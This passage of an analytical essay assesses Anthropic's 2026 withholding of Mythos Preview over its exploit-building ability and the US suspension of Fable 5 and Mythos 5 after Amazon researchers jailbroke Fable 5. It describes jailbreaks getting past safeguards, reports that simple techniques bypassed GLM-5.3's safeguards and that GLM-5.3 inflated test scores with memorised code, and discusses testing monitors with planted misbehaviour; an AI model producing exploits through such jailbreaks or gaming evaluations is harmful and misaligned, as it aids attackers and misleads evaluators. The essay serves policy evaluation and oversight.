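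Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. It made no redactions, and METR said its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. But a company with a veto could publish only favourable reviews, and outsiders would not know how many it had commissioned. Announcing each review before it starts would fix this, because people would notice if one never appeared.

Redactions are harder to fix. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the November review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would help others speed up their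 own development. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders can't tell which one led to a given redaction. A second reviewer, bound to secrecy but chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could check METR's reading of the evidence without making that evidence public.

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. This access would let them see much more than a finished report. Gyges argues that the comparison fails on one point, because a bank can't send its regulator away. Evaluators would need a legal right to stay and to report what they find.

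Preparing material for even a dependent reviewer can reveal problems before the review begins. Anthropic's July search of about 141,000 transcripts missed its fourth break-in, but the company noticed the set containing it while assembling transcripts for METR.

### Scoring the small predictions

A developer's judgement is easier to check on common events than on catastrophes. Before each release, a company could publish probabilities for dozens of outcomes it will learn within months, such as whether a type of misbehaviour will become more common, whether outside experts will break a safeguard within a week, or whether a second search of old transcripts will find an incident that the first missed. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour are an early example.

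Such a record builds up quickly. Suppose a company gives 90% probabilities to events that actually happen 70% of the time. The average evidence against its calibration from each prediction, on a logarithmic scale, is

*0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.154*

so about 15 independent predictions should be enough to favour the true rate by ten to one, compared with about 320 for the yearly epidemic forecasts.

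A company could improve its score by choosing easy questions, so outsiders should write at least some of the questions and compare the company's answers with a simple forecast, such as no change from the previous model. A company that answers small questions well may still answer large ones badly.

The most useful predictions are those the safety argument depends on. If a company claims that its monitors would catch a misbehaving model, it can predict what share of planted attempts at misbehavior they will catch, then let an outsider plant them. If it predicts 90% and they catch only 40%, it needs to change its estimate of catastrophic risk, even though no catastrophe has happened.

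## Two restrictions of 2026 judged after the fact

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking ability, and in June the US government forced the company to switch off two newer ones. No catastrophe followed either restriction, and none followed when similar models became public, so the outcomes are little help in judging whether the restrictions were justified. The same questions apply to both: what the decision maker knew at the time, what the alternative was, what can be inferred from the proxies, what was lost because of the restriction, and what remains unknowable.

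Anthropic is the only source for many of the facts, and several of its critics sell competing services or depend on access to its models.

### What Anthropic knew in April

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 technology, security and financial organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

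An attacker must be able to find a vulnerability, a mistake in software that someone could abuse, and build an exploit, the code that turns the mistake into an attack. Anthropic reported its most striking results in exploit building. The security company Intel 471 says that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times under similar conditions.

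UK AISI provided an outside check within a week. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026), the model succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

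Early evidence also suggested that the model was less special than it looked. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the piece of code containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. All eight found the flaw. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing service, but it published the full transcripts.

After a reader asked how the models would do once the flaw was fixed, Fort ran six of them three times each on the repaired code. Three reported a vulnerability every time, and only one was right every time. If a model reports a vulnerability in both the broken and the repaired code, its reports provide no evidence about either. Fort had also shown the models where to look, which is much of the work in a program with hundreds of thousands of files. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not show that small models could find and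 exploit the flaw unaided.

In April, then, Anthropic had strong evidence of a jump in exploit building and weaker evidence that the model found flaws others would miss.

### The alternative to withholding

Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone with the safeguards it had at the time. In its May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no one, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with filters that block a wide range of security requests. Anthropic says it doubled the staff working on those safeguards in the month before the launch.

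The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class, and after that Anthropic withheld only the model's hacking abilities, so the decision was closer to a staged release than to a lasting refusal.

Anthropic may have needed the nine weeks to build adequate filters, in which case the delay served its purpose. Alternatively, the April filters may have been nearly good enough, and the company may have held the model back partly for commercial reasons. Results from attacks on the April safeguards would help distinguish these explanations.

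*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it, because the risk of a global catastrophe was quite low. But a cyberattack can do enormous damage without being a global catastrophe, and a low risk of catastrophe doesn't show how many lesser attacks a release would have enabled.

### What the vulnerability counts measure

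By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. Outsiders can't check this total because publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers.

Anthropic published more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The scan produced 23,019 possible flaws. The numbers shrink at each step towards a repair:

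| Open-source scan, May 22 | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a human check because maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic pointed out that most reports were recent and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also conceded that its reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

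Six months later the gap was much wider. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings as of November 2, with 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck separately traced 442 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, including the list it used to identify exploited flaws, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such findings.

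Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of 0.6%, but most of those findings had not reached anyone who could repair them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that maintainers had received 4,866 valid findings that were still unfixed. Adding the 217 fixed ones gives 5,083 reported flaws, of which 4.3% were fixed. Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* gives the late May figures as 97 out of 1,596, or 6.1%. The share of reported flaws that were fixed therefore fell while the number of reports tripled. VulnCheck is right that repairs have not kept up, though the 0.6% exaggerates the problem.

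The ledger also appears to leave out what the Glasswing partners found in their own products, because it opened in May with 23,019 findings, exactly the total from Anthropic's open-source scan. Mozilla, a partner with early access, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release after testing Mythos Preview, more than the whole ledger lists as fixed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also had early access as a partner, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 serious ones. Nobody has published a repair rate for all the partners together.

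Some of the findings were poor. Of 34 Anthropic reports on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainer rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, judged six real but minor, and had yet to decide on nine. Curl is a hard test because its code has been audited unusually heavily. Across the ledger, Anthropic had withdrawn 419 findings and marked 1,654 as duplicates. VulnCheck's researcher had predicted that others would find the same flaws if they went unrepaired for long. If that explains the duplicates, Anthropic's lead in finding flaws was short, but attackers could have found the same flaws too, which made repairs more urgent.

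The two exploited flaws don't show that Anthropic overstated the danger, though VulnCheck treats them as a sign that it did. Attackers did not have the model, so the count measures how often they used flaws that defenders already knew about. As with the detained defendant, the restriction removed the evidence that would show what attackers could have done with Mythos Preview. The low count could mean that the findings were useless to attackers or that defenders repaired the flaws in time.

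#### The rise in disclosures

The research group Epoch AI counted serious CVEs from 21 major software organisations. Its *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) put the June total at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the April announcement. Epoch AI later revised that record from roughly 440 to 490, which lowers June's multiple to just over three. July's total was about 2,500, five times the revised record.

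Mythos Preview does not account for all of this increase. Poleg's similar count was already rising in February. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI released a capable model of its own, GPT-5.5, on April 23 and started a similar partner programme on May 7. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use of its model, and that much extra searching would raise the count even with an older model.

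Disclosures are an indirect measure of repairs, and the rise in disclosures is good evidence that large vendors dealt with far more flaws than before. Estimating how many attacks those repairs prevented would require knowing which of the flaws attackers would have found and used.

### Did GPT-5.5 show that the caution was unnecessary?

Critics of the April decision point out that GPT-5.5 had similar hacking scores, and that no disaster followed when OpenAI released it to the public 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

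The scores were similar partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's company-network attack in two of ten attempts and that early version finished it in three, a difference too small to be meaningful in so few runs. The newer version that Anthropic gave its partners finished the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Even a gap as large as six to two would occur by chance about one time in six if the models were equally good. However, the newer version also completed a second AISI simulation in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed that one.

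Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measured exploit building. It placed the partners' version about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five months). Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits. It thought earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages there were fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws mattered. The vulnerability counts therefore reflect skill at finding flaws, which is where the model stood out least.

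The test scores also don't reflect the safeguards that US companies keep on in the public versions of their hosted models. If a period without reported incidents follows the release of GPT-5.5 with safeguards, that is evidence about the model with safeguards, not without them.

It is weak evidence even about that. By December 5, GPT-5.5 had been public for 226 days, or 0.62 years. The likelihood ratio for a yearly catastrophe risk of 0.3% over one of 50% is

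*(0.997 ÷ 0.5)^0.62 ≈ 1.5*

so the quiet period barely counts even against a risk that would alarm everyone.

AI hacking in general did cause harm during this period. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from a consultancy that sells cyber services, cites reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous hacking tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Such harm does not by itself show that any particular American model played a part.

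Once GPT-5.5 was public, an attacker who could get past its safeguards had a fairly strong substitute for Mythos Preview. This lowered the marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's case for withholding it was weaker in May than on April 7.

### How much time the restriction bought

Attackers who wanted a model without safeguards had to wait for one with open weights, and the first of these were worse at hacking than the best models of the day. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 from February. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished the company-network attack once in ten attempts. It gained full control of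 the target in none of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. When it launched on August 14, Z.ai planned to restrict access to selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CAISI's September 17 assessment described it as open-weight. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

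The scores behind this claim are close. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. But Anthropic ran these tests, and it benefits if people believe its caution was justified and an open rival is dangerous.

Independent evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that it matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios set by the testing company Irregular, and that code it had memorised inflated its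 scores.

Open models caught up between mid-August and mid-September if Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, or in October or November if Barry's lag applies to Mythos Preview. By these estimates, the restriction delayed unguarded access to this level of ability by about four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the same range for the lag and describes such a gap as preparation time for defenders. In April, Logan Graham forecast that other companies would have similar models in six to 18 months.

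If the added risk were 0.2 percentage points a year, as in the invented $1 trillion example, four to seven months of restriction would avert $670 million to $1.2 billion in expected harm. The real added risk is unknown and depends partly on how many attackers April's safeguards would have stopped, since those attackers would have gained little from a public release.

Mozilla used the time to repair its browser within weeks, but thousands of reported flaws in open-source software were still unfixed in November, when anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled had broken into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run. The months that Glasswing gained gave defenders no head start against attacks at that level.

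### What withholding cost

The restriction most obviously hurt defenders outside Glasswing. Wider access might have made things worse for volunteers who maintain open-source code, because they already had more reports than they could handle and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that repair their own code had more to gain. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. The restriction denied these companies Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.7, which Epoch judged to be mostly better ranking and fewer false alarms.

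People who wanted the model for other work went nine weeks without a stronger assistant. No one has published an estimate of this loss, but it could be the largest, since far more people write code or reports than defend networks.

Nobody can find out which attackers would have used a public Mythos Preview, because most of them never tried to get it and would not admit to wanting it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

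Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | An executive order sets out the government's approach to advanced AI, including voluntary review of models before release. |
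| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models. |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic cannot check nationality, so it cuts off everyone. |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls. |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide. |

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, somewhat longer than the two weeks that Fortune reported.

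The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a partner in Glasswing, had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

The government published little about its reasons. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick only on lifting the controls, saying that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, whose team had benefited from early access to Mythos Preview, complained that there was no published threshold, no technical finding and no independent review. He also wrote that the administration had told its own testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order.

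The two sides disagreed about what had happened before the order. Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix it. Both accounts can be true, although Krikorian thought they could not. Anthropic may have heard the description, judged the problem minor and declined to change its filters.

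#### Weaker models could do the same

Anthropic then gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models, and an order to Anthropic could not stop them from using Kimi K2.7.

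Only Anthropic has reported these results, and it had a strong interest in getting them. They are at least plausible. Opus 4.6 was one of the models that reproduced the demonstration, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released during the suspension, had similar hacking ability to Opus 4.6. More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless and said that comparable abilities existed elsewhere, but they did not test Amazon's method.

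Anthropic's finding came after the order, so it can't count against the decision officials made on June 12. They could not know then whether a small change to the method would unlock the more dangerous abilities. Their general worry was also reasonable. On June 22, the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US and four other countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Switching off a hosted model is quick and reversible, so a short stop was a defensible way to find out how bad the problem was.

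That defence weakens with time. Testers who have the report should be able to run its requests through older models within days. Yet on June 23, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the administration was still debating how best to release the two models, and that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations.

The order also fitted the evidence poorly. A way around Fable 5's filters did not justify taking Mythos 5 away from vetted partners, who already had a version with fewer filters. And if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have left American criminals with access.

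The government had narrower alternatives. Anthropic already sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the government could have asked it to send every security-related request there for a few days. People using Fable 5 for anything else would have noticed little.

#### What 19 days could avert

Nineteen days is 0.052 years. If having Fable 5 available added 0.2 percentage points of yearly risk, as in the invented example, the suspension averted

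*0.002 × 0.052 ≈ 0.0001*

or about one chance in 9,600 of a $1 trillion loss, worth roughly $100 million. That is generous to the suspension, because the figure describes a release that gives attackers substantial new help. It also assumes that the harm would not simply happen later. An attacker who needed Fable 5 on June 20 could wait until July 1.

The suspension could prevent harm permanently only if something improved in the meantime. During it, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own measurement, blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI also thought this of the old safeguards, the case for the suspension was even weaker. Anthropic could also have trained the filter without suspending the model, so the suspension itself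 prevented only the misuse that Amazon's method would have enabled during that work.

#### What defenders lost

Selected US organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for 14 days, and other partners for longer. Anthropic and its partners had found about 10,000 serious flaws in the 45 days after the April announcement. At that pace, 19 days without any model would delay the discovery of about 4,200 flaws, which is a ceiling on the damage. The real number was probably far lower. The order named only the two new models, so partners who could go back to Mythos Preview, which was only modestly worse than Mythos 5, lost little. For open-source projects, where repairs were the bottleneck, a pause in discoveries might not have delayed any repairs.

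Epoch's count of serious disclosures kept rising through June and July. The increase is only weak evidence of little damage, because organisations often disclose flaws months after finding them.

Other drawbacks lasted beyond July 1. The new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A manager at the security company Black Duck told ITPro that customers around the world had become wary of depending on models that could disappear from the market overnight. Neither Anthropic nor the government has quantified either effect.

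### The settlement and a scale for jailbreaks

To end the dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

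- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the method.

Capability gain is the same thing as marginal risk, which changes as other models become available, so each score should be dated. A jailbreak that scored high in April could score low in September, after the release of GLM-5.3.

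The June outline gave no rule for combining the four scores, and the rule matters. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3:

| Invented jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular trick that unlocks only what free models already do | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| An obscure method that unlocks expert-level attacks | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

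Adding the scores ranks the harmless trick above the dangerous method. Multiplying them avoids this, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero however easy it is to use.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on gain and breadth. The public record is too thin to score the other two. But Anthropic wrote the scale, ran the tests and had a product to restore, so someone else should score the jailbreak. If CAISI had had such a scale on June 12, and a set score at which the government would act, officials could have run the comparison with weaker models before acting, or within days of a temporary stop.

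### Verdicts on the two decisions

The percentages below are judgements. Each is the estimated chance that a careful reviewer would keep the verdict after seeing the missing data.

| | Verdict | Confidence | Missing data that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding Mythos Preview: reasoning | Sound | 75% | Tests of the safeguards Anthropic had in April; its internal comparison of the options |
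| Withholding Mythos Preview: effect | Probably a small reduction in the risk of serious attacks | 65% | When partners repaired their flaws, and which of those flaws attackers later tried to use |
| Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5: reasoning | Defensible for a few days, poor for 19 | 70% | Secret evidence that the jailbreak reached more dangerous abilities or that attackers had it |
| Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5: effect | Little reduction in risk, and probably a net loss | 65% | Use of the method by anyone outside Amazon; which models partners could still use |

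Anthropic's reasoning was sound because it had measured a large jump in a dangerous skill and could not yet show that its safeguards would contain it. It could have withdrawn a hosted model later, but attackers would have kept any exploits they had already built. It also made wider release conditional on stronger safeguards, and it released a guarded model when it judged that condition met. The main weakness is that the condition had no numerical threshold. The dispute over when Anthropic should have published its risk discussion is about whether it followed its own policy and does not change this verdict.

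Glasswing's effect is less certain than the reasoning behind it, because the best evidence of benefit, the partners' repairs, is mostly private, and the public evidence from open-source projects is discouraging. The benefit could be considerable if partners repaired most of their 10,000 flaws before September, but if their repair record resembles the one in the ledger, Glasswing mainly produced a long list of flaws that were known but not repaired.

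The government may have had better reasons for the suspension than it published, so confidence in that verdict is only 70%. Secrecy can protect sources, but officials could have published when they learned that weaker models did the same, and why they kept the suspension in place after that.

Anthropic has some of the missing data on the suspension's effect. Fable 5 was public for three days before the order, and the logs from those days could show whether anyone outside Amazon had used the method. A confirmed attack would considerably strengthen the government's case, but finding none would be only modest evidence against it, because criminals had only three days to discover the method.
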